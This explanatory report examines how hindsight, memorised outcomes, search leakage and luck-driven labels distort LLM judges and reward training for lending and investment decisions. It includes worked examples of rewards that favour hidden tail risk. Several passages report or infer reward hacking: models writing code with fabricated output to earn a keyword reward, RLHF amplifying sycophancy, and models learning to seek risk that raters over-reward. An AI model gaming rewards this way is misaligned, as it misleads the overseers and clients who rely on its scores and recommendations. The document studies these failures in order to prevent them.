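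For older cases, a developer can train a model only on text from before the decision. This rules out memory of the result if the dates on the training text are right. *Large Language Models* (2024) sets out conditions for using these models in economics, and it similarly bases its conclusions on what researchers can guarantee about the training data. The main drawback is the amount of computing required. A bank reviewing loans from 2010 and 2018 would need a separate model for each period, or one whose training text stops in 2010 and so lacks the next eight years. Gao and colleagues cite a time-limited model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 70 billion in the model they tested. A model that small might avoid hindsight but still interpret financial accounts poorly.

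### Removing names and dates

Anonymising the data is cheaper and lets a bank keep using a strong model. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) describes a trading system that replaces ticker symbols and the names of companies, subsidiaries and products with neutral codes before passing the data to its models.

Anonymising text also removes useful information. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss on credit ratings. GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade each company within twelve months. All the calls took place after the model's training cutoff, so it could not have remembered the downgrades. Its estimates were still better with the original transcripts than with anonymised ones.

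They give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs, which could be another sign of trouble at a failing retailer or a sign of discipline at a profitable technology firm. After anonymisation, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees". About 41% of the loss came from evidence that had disappeared or that the model no longer picked out, and 59% came from the model reading the same passage differently.

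Wu and colleagues also looked for signs of memory in calls from the year before the cutoff and found little. For this task, anonymising therefore made the estimates worse without an obvious benefit. The test covered one older model and one year of calls, so it doesn't show that memory is harmless in credit decisions generally.

LLM judges can also identify anonymised cases from the details that remain. A $765 million federal loan to make drug ingredients would still point to Kodak if the company's name were removed. Jia's masked snapshots contained only economic statistics, but GPT-5.5 named the correct year for every one from before 2025. Removing only the date may also leave other clues. For GPT-5.4-mini, the background information accompanying the snapshots increased the crisis gap by 19.4 points, more than the date did (14.4).

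If a bank removes the details that identify a case so that the judge can't recall the result, it often also removes information needed to judge the case. When Wu and colleagues put back one type of detail at a time, numbers and the names of companies and people restored the most predictive value.

A bank can check an anonymised file by asking the judge to name the company and the year. A correct answer shows that the anonymisation failed, but a wrong one doesn't prove that it worked, because a model can contain information that is missing from its answers. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a model's internal activity gave better estimates of companies' financial figures than its written answers did.

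### Correcting for memory

The simplest correction is to tell the model to ignore the result, but this works poorly. Jia cites research in which models told to ignore everything after a certain date showed a 52% performance gap compared with models that lacked the later information.

Another method, by Merchant and Levy, adjusts the probabilities of a model's possible next words using two extra models, one for the knowledge to forget and one for the knowledge to keep. It avoids retraining the main model, but the user needs to have access to those probabilities and build the two extra models.

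A bank could instead use the recall query to find the cases that a judge remembers and leave them out. In Gao and colleagues' data, dropping every company-day with a LAP of 0.95 or more would remove 23% of the sample. The cuts would be heaviest in years like 2020, so the remaining cases would contain too few crises. Subtracting the effect of memory from each score would keep those cases, but the bank would need a value for γ, which their test doesn't provide.

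### Leaks through web search

A judge that can search the web may find the result even if its training data end before the decision. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that this filter is unreliable. Publishers update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars on old articles show current news.

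El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters on about 390 forecasting questions whose answers were already known (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*). With Google's filter on, 41% of the questions had at least one page that gave away the answer, and with DuckDuckGo's, 55% did. A page can also hint at the answer by what it omits, as when a timeline of conflict between America and Iran runs to 2025 without mentioning a war.

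Leaked answers improved forecasts by gpt-oss-120b on 93 yes-or-no questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 or 0), so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with leak-free pages and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks.

Better search systems leak much less. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater and estimates that about 1.65% of the system's search results revealed later information. A language model flagged 236 of 4,411 results as leaks. People then checked 502 results and found that only 16 of 81 flags were correct and that the model had missed 9 leaks, so it had caught 16 of 25, or 64%. Applied to the full set, these rates give about 47 correct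 flags and 26 missed leaks, for a total of 73 leaks.

This estimate is probably too low. Flagged results made up 16% of the checked sample but only 5% of the full set, which makes the model seem better at catching leaks than it was. Of the 421 unflagged results checked by people, 9 (2.1%) were leaks. If those 421 were a random sample of unflagged results, the model missed about 89 leaks in the full set, and the overall leak rate is closer to 3%.

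Removing every flagged response barely changed the system's Brier score, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But the leak rate depends on the model doing the searching. When Alur and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, 17.09% of queries leaked, affecting 57% of the questions in one test. The chance of seeing at least one leak also grows with the number of results a judge reads, reaching 28% after 20 independent results at a leak rate of 1.65%.

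*OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters, found a similar rate of 1.37% in 10,000 results that had passed its filter. An archive of pages saved before the decision would be safer than a filter. A judge that has the complete file from the time of the decision may not need to search.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, compared leaks from memory with leaks from search. They split each model's explanation into claims, checked when each one first became public, and weighted each one by its effect on the forecast. If three claims have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last depends on later information, the leakage is 20%. The table covers 1,942 questions about events before the models' training cutoffs.

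| Leakage | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to respect the date, no search | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Date-filtered search, with leaked claims removed | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Removing the leaked claims lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points compared with search alone, and some of that lost accuracy had come from the leaks. The method can only find leaks that appear in the explanation, so it would miss a remembered result that changed a forecast but wasn't mentioned.

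### The missing evidence on judges

All these measurements of memory come from models asked to predict or recall something. Searches have found no experiment on whether remembering a return or default changes the score an LLM judge gives a decision. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses an LLM judge to rate the reasoning behind forecasts. The judge's scores differed from people's by an average of 0.42 points on a five-point scale, but this comparison doesn't show whether memory affected them. *ValueBlindBench* can't measure that effect either, because its scores predate the returns. It also cites evidence that LLM judges reward longer and more confident explanations, and using new cases would not remove that weakness.

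Remembering the result could affect judges less than forecasters, because a remembered price is the answer to a forecasting question but doesn't show whether a memo's reasoning was sound. It could also affect judges more, because a memo that recommends selling Kodak contradicts what the judge remembers and may look like a factual mistake. Contaminated scores would also be harder to spot than contaminated forecasts. Suspiciously accurate forecasts are a warning sign, but a judge's scores can't be checked the same way because there is no list of correct scores for decision quality.

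An experimenter could test whether a judge's memory of results affects its scores by having it score each memo twice, once anonymised and once with the real name and date. Suppose adding the name and date raises scores by 0.9 points for memos recommending shares that later rose, and lowers them by 0.6 for memos recommending shares that later fell, a difference of 1.5. Some of this difference may be legitimate, because a company's name gives information about its prospects. So the experimenter would repeat the test on memos written after the judge's training cutoff, whose results can't be in its training data. If the difference there is 0.3 points, memory accounts for the other 1.2. That estimate would be too low if the judge could identify some of the older companies even without their names.

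## What a model learns from labels that depend on luck

When a rater knows how a decision turned out, the label has three parts:

label = decision quality + b × luck + noise

Luck is the actual result minus the average result one could expect from the file available when the decision was made. The rater adds b points for each unit of luck, so an outcome-blind label has b = 0. Noise covers everything else, such as haste or a generous mood. Training responds to averages over many labels, so luck does lasting harm mainly when it changes those averages.

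### When luck only slows learning

For the $100,000 loan with a 5% risk of default, luck is plus $3,600 after a repayment and minus $68,400 after a default. Suppose the approval deserves 7 out of 10, and the rater adds half a point for every $10,000 of luck. Ignoring other noise, the label is 7.18 after a repayment and 3.58 after a default, and its average is

0.95 × 7.18 + 0.05 × 3.58 = 7.00

The luck cancels out because it averages zero and the rater's label changes linearly with it. If the luck is also independent across loans, the average label over many similar loans is close to 7, and the best decision still gets the highest average label. However, the bank needs more data. If the other noise has a standard deviation of one point, luck raises the variance of each label from 1 to about 1.62, so the bank needs 62% more labels for the same precision.

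Luck is much more expensive when the result itself is the reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect training that compares several answers to each prompt. The key quantity is

J = P(reward for a good answer) − P(reward for a bad answer)

Suppose a model earns 1 when the share it picks beats the market over ten days and 0 otherwise. If good picks beat the market 54% of the time and poor picks 46%, the difference, J, is 0.08. By Rad and colleagues' formulas, a model whose picks are half good and half poor would learn 8% as fast as it would with a perfect reward. The formulas also predict that training reaches the same end point as with a perfect reward whenever J is above zero, makes no progress when J is zero, and makes the model worse when J is negative. Their experiments with a small model writing Python code showed the predicted change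 at J = 0.

That prediction leaves out the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, point out that with this penalty, random errors can also lower the final result. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

exp(reward gap / λ)

where the gap is the difference in average reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, a perfect reward multiplies the odds of a good pick by about 22,000. The luck-based reward, with its gap of 0.08, multiplies them by only 2.2. A model that started with half good picks would end with 69%, however long it trained. Good picks still score best on average, but the model never learns to choose them reliably.

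A developer who knows the error rates can correct the reward by subtracting the chance that a poor answer earns it, then dividing by J. In the share example, a pick that beats the market would score (1 − 0.46) / 0.08 = 6.75, and one that doesn't would score −5.75. Good picks then average 1 and poor picks 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested this correction on maths problems, with error rates of 10% and 20%, and got results close to those from error-free rewards. The correction is harder to use on share picks, because nobody knows the true error rates and each corrected score is a very noisy estimate of 1 or 0.

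### When luck changes which decision scores best

**Gains count for more than losses.** Suppose raters add 0.10 points for each percentage point of good luck but subtract only 0.04 for each point of bad luck. Because luck averages zero, its good and bad sides are equally large on average, and the average label becomes

decision quality + ½ × (0.10 − 0.04) × average size of luck

Suppose raters respond more to gains than to equal losses. A cautious portfolio deserves a score of 7.0, and a riskier one deserves 6.6. Luck is equally likely to raise or lower their returns, by 2 points for the cautious portfolio and 20 for the riskier one. Their average labels are 7.06 and 7.20, so the worse decision gets the higher score. Collecting more labels only increases the model's confidence in the wrong ranking. If raters respond more to losses instead, the model learns too much caution.

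**Many cases share one market period.** A bank collects thousands of investment memos from a single year in which the market does 12 percentage points better than anyone had reason to expect. Half the memos recommend shares that move 1.5 times as much as the market, and half recommend shares that move 0.5 times as much. If raters add 0.05 points to a memo's rating for each percentage point of luck, the first group gains 0.9 points on average and the second gains 0.3. A model trained on these ratings learns to score memos that recommend the more volatile shares 0.6 points higher, though the two groups are equally good.

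After a bad year the model would learn the reverse, so this luck averages out only across years. If the market's yearly surprise has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, the false gap has a standard deviation of 0.8 points with one year of data and about 0.25 points with ten independent years. Adding memos from the same year doesn't reduce the standard deviation.

**One option has no result.** Suppose raters add one point when a loan is repaid and subtract two when it defaults. They are responding to the result itself, not to how far it differs from what the file justified, so their response need not average zero. A loan with a 20% risk of default loses the bank $2,400 on average. Refusing it deserves 6.5, say, and approving it 6.2. But the approval gains

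0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points

on average and ends at 6.6. The refusal stays at 6.5, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### An incentive taken from real rewards

The rewards that clients gave their agents in Tilburg suggest how large such a distortion could be. When clients knew the result, each extra point invested raised the reward by about 0.46 points after a win and made no measurable difference after a loss. With a one-in-three chance of a win, it therefore raised the agent's expected reward by about

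1/3 × 0.46 + 2/3 × 0 ≈ 0.15 points

An agent who invested 80 points instead of 20 could expect about 9 points more, whether the client wanted a bold investment or a cautious one. A model trained on these rewards to choose the amount would get the highest average reward by investing all 100 points.

This calculation uses average effects as an illustration and does not measure what any agent or model did. The data come from only 33 clients, and the agents chose how much to invest, so large investments may have differed from small ones in other ways. The effect after a loss may also not be exactly zero. If clients had cut the reward by 0.23 points for each extra point lost, the incentive would have disappeared.

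Knowing the result didn't make clients more generous overall. At the stated odds, the average reward from clients who knew it works out to about 16.6 points, compared with 18.9 from those who didn't. But the clients who didn't know the result showed no statistically significant tendency to reward larger investments more.

More risk was not necessarily bad in Tilburg, because the asset had a positive expected return and a risk-tolerant client might have wanted all 100 points in it. But the agents' incentive to buy more of the asset doesn't depend on that return. If a win had paid 150% instead of 250%, the asset would have lost 16.7% on average. Clients who paid more for bigger wins and ignored the size of losses would still have encouraged agents to buy more of it.

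### How a reward model passes the bias on

A reward model normally sees the file and the answer but not the result, so it can learn the effect of luck only where luck correlates with something in the text. Luck that is independent of the text tends to average out over similar files. But if most of the memos about shipping companies date from a year when freight rates soared, the model may learn to score memos higher for recommending a shipping company.

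Choices between two answers create a further problem, because they record who won and not by how much. Imagine credit officers who always prefer the answer recommending approval if the loan was repaid, and the one recommending refusal if it defaulted. For a loan with a 25% risk of default, approval wins 75% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then gives approval a lead of

ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.1

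although the loan loses $6,000 on average. With these labels, approval stays ahead until the risk reaches 50%, far above the true break-even point of 16.7%.

Real raters would be less extreme, but even a small shift can grow during training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace how this could happen when stress changes raters' preferences. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no data on actual raters, but their algebra applies to any influence that pushes labels in one direction. Suppose that 20% of labels come from raters who know the result, and that this makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the riskier of two answers. If the answers would otherwise have tied, the riskier one now wins

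50% + 0.20 × 15% = 53%

of the comparisons, and its lead in the reward model is ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the riskier answer by exp(1.2), or about 3.3. A model that used to give each answer half the time would give the riskier one 77% of the time. This is the ideal end point for that penalty, and training that stops earlier or penalises change more heavily would move the model less.

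How much a bias grows also depends on how the model behaved before training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that light training makes a behaviour more common if, among the starting model's own answers, those that show it score higher on average. A model that took the riskier option 1% of the time would reach only about 3% in the example above, because so few of its answers were risky to begin with. Under heavier training, a few answers with extremely high scores can outweigh a lower average, so a reward model that usually marks risky memos down could still push a model toward risk if it scores a few of them that high.

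Shapira and colleagues studied models that agree with a user's false beliefs. In their computational experiments, reward gaps were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also showed that a developer can cause the same change without training the model, by having it write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

Reward models stay fairly accurate when some of their training labels are purely random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that with 25% of the training labels random, accuracy was 0.804 on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Accuracy was 0.757 with 50% random labels and 0.532, close to guessing, with 100%. This much noise may be common. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human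 preferences, are noisy, and warns that reward models tend to memorise erroneous patterns.

Software that cleans noisy labels may miss outcome bias. As *CleanRM* (2026) points out, standard methods generally assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong. Knowing the result probably flips labels on close calls much more often than on easy ones. If it flips 2% of the easy labels and 30% of the close ones, a correction based on the overall rate would overcorrect the easy labels and undercorrect the close ones.

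### What comparing answers to the same case cancels

When realised returns are the reward, training can compare each answer's reward with its group's average. Suppose a model writes a group of four answers, two picking share A and two picking share B. Based on the file, it was reasonable to expect A to match the market and B to beat it by one percentage point. By luck, A then does 4 points better than expected and B does 2 points worse.

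| | Market rises 5% | Market falls 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Return on A | 9% | −1% |
| Return on B | 4% | −6% |
| Group average | 6.5% | −3.5% |
| A minus average | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| B minus average | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The market's move doesn't affect the comparison, which removes a large source of noise. The luck specific to A and B remains, and here it makes the worse pick look better. Writing a hundred answers instead of four wouldn't help, because every answer that picks A gets the same 4 points from luck.

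The market's move cancels out only if all the answers are equally exposed to it. If one of the answers that picked B had recommended cash instead, with no return, it would score −5.5 in the rising market and +2 in the falling one. A model trained mostly on rising markets would therefore learn to avoid cash.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as Sun and colleagues did, also cancels the dollar amounts of a loan's gain and loss. With six approvals and two refusals, each approval scores about +0.58 after a repayment and −0.58 after a default. For a loan with a 25% risk of default, approval averages

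0.75 × 0.58 − 0.25 × 0.58 = +0.29

so training encourages a loan that loses money. As with the officers' choices, the break-even risk has moved from 16.7% to 50%. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division, which would keep the dollar amounts and restore the correct break-even point.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs and sometimes reversed the test results for every answer in a group at once. Reversing a group's results with probability p shrinks the average training signal to 1 − 2p times its clean value. For Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the average score stayed within about one percentage point of clean training when p was 20% or less and within about two at 30%, though the margins of error allow larger losses. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

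A bet on whether a share will beat the market is similar, because one result decides whether all the "buy" answers or all the "don't buy" answers win. If buying is the better choice and succeeds 54% of the time, the result favors the worse answer 46% of the time. That exceeds the noise level at which Plesner and colleagues saw performance drop.

Luck in historical cases is also harder to average out than the errors in these experiments. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the errors could average out over repeated passes. A share has only one history, so a model that trains on the same ten days five times gets labels affected by the same luck each time. Averaging out that luck requires new cases, preferably from other periods.

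### Luck that a model can seek out

Whether a model can learn to trigger a faulty reward matters more than how often the fault occurs at the start. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with deliberately flawed rewards. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. The researchers then rewarded any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and do mostly correct arithmetic, but they stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they wrote code with made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, and accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low.

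A model that recommends investments can't make a share rise, but it can affect how much its results depend on luck by recommending larger stakes or more volatile shares. Luck may therefore be more than a harmless random error. If raters reward big wins generously and treat big losses like small ones, recommending more risk works like the word "python" in those experiments. This comparison is an inference, since Egashira and colleagues tested only arithmetic.

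Technical fixes might not be enough. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that two advanced methods for stabilising training did no better than the basic one when the data were truly noisy. Gupta and Joshi reconcile this with the more optimistic results by noting that those studies used random errors, whereas the wrong answers in *Noisy Data* followed the model's own mistakes. In finance, this might happen when a model that already favours fashionable companies trains on labels from a year when those companies did well.

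None of these experiments on faulty rewards used investment or lending decisions. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. It is therefore unknown how much outcome bias a reward model would learn from raters' labels on loan files or investment memos, or how much extra risk a model trained with that reward model would take. Researchers could find out by having one group of raters label memos with the results shown and another group label the same memos without them, then training a model on each set of labels. If the memos described invented assets with known odds, the researchers could also calculate whether any extra risk was worth taking.

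## Rewards that favour hidden tail risk

Some strategies earn a small regular income by accepting tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. They look excellent until the loss occurs, so a reward based on short track records can teach a model to recommend them.

Consider a strategy that earns 0.5% more than cash in 99% of months and loses 60% in the other 1%. Its expected monthly return above cash is

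0.99 × 0.5% − 0.01 × 60% = 0.495% − 0.6% ≈ −0.1%

so most investors would do better to hold cash. But if the months are independent, the chance of a whole year without a loss is 0.99¹², or about 89%, and the chance of three such years is 0.99³⁶, or about 70%. The strategy ends a clean year 6.2% ahead of cash and three clean years 19.7% ahead.

Taking tail risk can be a reasonable decision. This strategy would break even if the monthly chance of a crash were 0.5 / 60.5, or about 0.83%. If the chance were 0.5%, it would gain about 0.2% a month on average, which might suit an investor who could afford the loss. A few years of returns can't show whether the chance is 0.5% or 1%.

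### Selling protection against a crash

Investors usually get returns like these by selling options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell something at a fixed price, the strike, until a certain date. The buyer pays the seller a premium for this right. If the strike is well below today's price, the option usually expires worthless and the seller keeps the premium. In a crash, the seller has to cover the buyer's losses below the strike.

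In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) applied this strategy to real market prices from 1992 to 1999 and called the imaginary fund Capital Decimation Partners. On December 20, 1991, with the S&P 500 share index at 387.04, the $10 million fund sold 2,300 put contracts with a strike of 360, about 7% below the index. Each contract covered 100 units of the index at $4.625 a unit, so the premiums came to about $1.06 million. Four weeks later the index had risen, the options had fallen to $1.125 a unit, and the fund had gained $805,000, or 8.1%.

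If the index had instead ended 20% lower, at about 310, the fund would have owed about $11.6 million, more than its capital and the premiums combined. The index had fallen by about that much in a single day in October 1987, but no crash of that size occurred during the eight years of Lo's record.

| 1992–1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
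| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The fund's worst month was August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt, and the fund lost another 16.2% in September. Its two best months followed, and it ended the year up 87.3%. A reviewer that December could easily have concluded that the strategy had passed a severe test.

A lender can be in much the same position, because interest is limited and a default is expensive. In an invented example, a bank makes $100,000 loans to house builders in one region. Each loan earns $1,500 after funding costs if the builder repays and loses $60,000 if the builder defaults. In 19 years out of 20, only 1% of the builders default, and the bank makes an average of $885 per loan. In the other year, house prices collapse, half the builders default, and the bank loses an average of $29,250 per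 loan. Over the long run it loses about $620 per loan, yet it has a 77% chance of five profitable years in a row. Data on thousands more loans from those years would still show a default rate of about 1%.

Ordinary statistics can miss this shared risk. Lo describes two funds whose only link is a rare shock. The shock has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any period, and its variance is ten times that of each fund's own fluctuations. During the shock, the correlation between the funds is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over the whole record it is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1), or about 0.01, so the funds look unrelated.

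### How the strategy scores against cash

In a year without a crash, any reward that rises with returns ranks the 0.5%-a-month strategy above cash. If the reward is the raw return, enough independent months will reverse this ranking, because one crash loses as much as 120 good months earn. But 100 independent months have a 37% chance of containing no crash, and thousands of training cases from one calm period may also contain none.

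Some common adjustments prevent the reversal even when the data contain crashes at the right frequency. Capping the penalty for a loss at anything below 49.5% makes the strategy's average reward positive. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, as in Trade-R1, has a similar effect. When half the answers to a prompt recommend the strategy and half recommend cash, the strategy scores +1 in a good month and −1 in a crash, for an average of +0.98.

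Raters who choose whichever option earned more over twelve months would pick the strategy 89% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices would score it ln(0.886 / 0.114), or about 2.1 points, higher than the alternative. Scores out of ten have a related weakness, because the lowest possible score limits how much a crash can reduce the average. If raters give the strategy 8 after a clean year and 1 after a crash, it averages 7.2, above the steady 6 they give cash.

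An LLM judge that sees only the two track records could make the same mistake. If it reads the reasoning instead, its ranking depends on whether the memo explains what would happen in a crash and how heavily the judge weighs that. None of the experiments on LLM judges described earlier included a rare, severe loss, so the size of this problem is unknown.

### How an unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one

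Foster and Young (2007) showed in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a fund manager with no skill can reproduce a skilled manager's returns for years without knowing how the skilled manager earns them.

In their simplest example, Foster and Young imagine a manager called Oz who starts a fund with $100 million. Oz sells about 111 options at $100,000 each. Each option pays its buyer $1 million if a certain event happens by the end of the year, and the chance of that is 10%. Oz puts all the money, about $111 million, into Treasury bills that pay 4%. Nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million. If the event does happen, the fund pays out $111 million and has about $4.5 million left. Oz charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of returns above 4%. The fund has a 59% chance of lasting five years without a crash, and Oz can expect over $19 million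 in fees for returns that on average are close to those of the Treasury bills.

The general method works for any target. To multiply a fund of size w by x, the manager sells q options that each pay $1 in a crash and sell for v. The fund must be able to pay every buyer, so

w + vq = q, which gives q = w / (1 − v)

If the manager chooses options with v = 1 − 1/x, then q = xw. The fund grows to xw if the options expire worthless, and at fair prices the chance of this is at least 1/x. Repeating the trade for T years gives

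P(matching the whole record) ≥ 1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

where each x is one year's growth relative to a benchmark such as government bonds. An imitator can therefore beat the benchmark by 10% a year for ten years with a probability of at least 1 / 1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%. The proof assumes that prices follow the standard model used to value options, that the manager can sell options at those values, and that fees are never negative.

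Foster and Young then tested several changes to the fees. Paying a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak doesn't deter imitators, because their funds rise every year until they crash. Holding back the bonus for ten years still leaves an expected payment of about $43 million on a $100 million fund, since the few funds that survive have grown so much.

Penalties fail for a subtler reason. Let the manager deposit an amount δ, which is forfeited in a crash, and let X be the skilled manager's total growth relative to the benchmark. The skilled manager could invest the deposit privately instead, so the job is worth taking only if the fee φ exceeds δ(X − 1). An imitator earns the fee with probability 1/X and otherwise loses the deposit, so imitation pays if

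φ / X > δ(1 − 1/X)

Multiplying both sides by X gives φ > δ(X − 1), the same condition. Any penalty that deters risk-neutral imitators therefore also deters skilled managers. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, the published version of this research, concludes that no pay scheme can distinguish the two groups by returns alone, and that reforms also need to make managers' positions and strategies transparent.

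The result on penalties doesn't carry over to training a model, because a model can't turn down the job and a developer can make its reward as negative as necessary. But the 38.6% figure is about the record, so it applies however the developer sets the reward. The model also doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. Foster and Young point out that investors lose just as much from managers who have fooled themselves.

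### Why the Sharpe ratio fails

Many investors adjust returns for risk with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of that return. Multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 gives a yearly one. Lo's fund had a yearly ratio of 1.94, about twice the S&P 500's 0.98.

In a period without the rare large loss, the strategy returns exactly 0.5% every month, so its Sharpe ratio has no upper limit. Adding monthly noise with a standard deviation of 0.5% lowers the yearly ratio to about 3.5. When the loss is included at its true odds, the standard deviation is about 6% and the yearly ratio is −0.06.

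Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) give an idea of how high a Sharpe ratio of 3.5 is in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*. They imagined analysts who always knew which half of the companies in their industry would do better over the next year. With money spread equally across industries, these analysts would have achieved a ratio of only 4.26 between 1981 and 1999. They would never have lost money, but their gains would have varied in size, and the Sharpe ratio counts an unusually large gain as risk.

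A fund can raise its Sharpe ratio by giving up some of its gains. If it earns either 1% or 9% above cash each month with equal probability, its average is 5%, its standard deviation is 4%, and its monthly ratio is 1.25. If it gives up everything above 3%, the average falls to 2% and the standard deviation to 1%, so the ratio rises to 2.

Goetzmann and colleagues worked out which payoffs give the highest possible ratio without any skill. They assume that a trader can buy or sell a payoff for every possible state of the market. The best payoff above cash in each state is

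m + γ × (1 − p̂ / p), with γ = m / (Σ p̂² / p − 1)

where m is the target average return, p is the state's real probability, and p̂ is the probability implied by market prices. Protection against crashes is usually expensive, so p̂ is larger than p in a crash. If a crash has a real probability of 1% but prices imply 4%, the payoff is 3γ below the average. In a boom, the payoff can never exceed m + γ. A trader can approximate this pattern by selling options on both large rises and large falls.

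By this reasoning, rewarding a model for its Sharpe ratio would favour strategies with capped gains and large losses in crashes, even if the training data contained the right number of crashes. Goetzmann and colleagues also found that traders with a poor record so far can raise their expected Sharpe ratio by borrowing to take more risk.

### A measure that resists manipulation

Goetzmann and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). It resembles an average of the satisfaction that a risk-averse investor would get from each period's return. For monthly data, the formula is

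Θ = 12 / (1 − A) × ln(average of [(1 + r) / (1 + c)]^(1 − A))

where r is the month's return, c is the return on cash, and A sets how strongly the investor dislikes large losses. With A = 3, the strategy scores 12 × ln(1.005), or about +6.0% a year, in a clean window. With one crash in 100 months, the average inside the logarithm is

0.99 × 1.005⁻² + 0.01 × 0.4⁻² ≈ 1.043

and the score is −6 × ln(1.043), or about −25% a year. An investor with these preferences would regard the strategy as no better than a safe asset that trails cash by that much. One crash now cancels about 530 good months instead of 120.

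Large gains add progressively less to this score, and large losses subtract progressively more. Each month also enters the average separately, so a bad record gives a manager no reason to take extra risk afterwards. This protection holds only under certain conditions, including that A is set so that a manager with no special information does best by holding the benchmark. The measure also can't penalise a crash that hasn't happened, so the strategy still beats cash in a year without one.

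### Evidence from LLM trading agents

*LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on options trading in a simulation based on 2025 market data. In two short-term tasks, the models tended to lose a little and occasionally win a lot, which is the opposite of hidden tail risk. There were 38 extreme gains and 5 extreme losses across both tasks. Every model's median return was negative. GPT-OSS-120B averaged +0.14% on options that expired the same day, but its median was −3.20%, so its average depended on a few large wins.

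In a third task, the models had to protect a portfolio by buying puts. All eight earned 3 to 14 percentage points less than they would have by just holding the shares, but seven reduced the maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, by 1.5 to 9.2 points. A reward based only on returns would have penalised that protection. The comparison covers just five shares per model, so it can't show whether the protection was worth its price.

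Luo and colleagues did not train the models on returns, so their results can't show whether such training would lead a model to sell crash protection. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), which includes tests on the market shocks of 2022 and 2023, reports different weaknesses. Agents with many assets to choose from concentrated their portfolios without regard to correlation. Feedback about risk changed the agents' later plans, but tests with placebo and contrary feedback suggested that they followed it too readily.

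### Longer windows and risk penalties

A developer could wait for more data. But a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash in the 0.5%-a-month strategy takes 298 months, or about 25 years, and estimating the probability of a crash takes longer still. Lo gives the number of years needed as

T = p(1 − p) / s²

where p is the yearly probability of the event and s is the acceptable standard error. For a 5% event and a standard error of one percentage point, that is 475 years. Combining the records of many funds helps only if they crash at different times. Lo also warns that few hedge-fund databases keep the records of funds that have closed, so the crashes may be missing from the data.

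A stricter statistical test can help prevent false confidence. *A Markov test for alpha* (Young, Foster and Stine) proposes one based on Markov's inequality, which implies that a fund with no skill has at most a 1 in 20 chance of growing to 20 times its benchmark. A fund that beats its benchmark by 0.5% a month takes about 50 years to reach that level. With monthly noise of 0.5%, the same record would be significant in an ordinary t-test after about four months. Lo's fund grew to about six times the S&P 500's value, so by this simple bound an unskilled manager would have had up to a 17% chance of matching it. The drawback is that a truly skilled manager with the same 0.5% monthly gain would also need 50 years to pass.

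Penalties based on past losses still require data. Value-at-risk at 95% is the loss that a strategy does not exceed in 95% of months. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of months. The table applies both, along with the earlier measures, to the 0.5%-a-month strategy.

| Measure | In a clean year | At the true odds |
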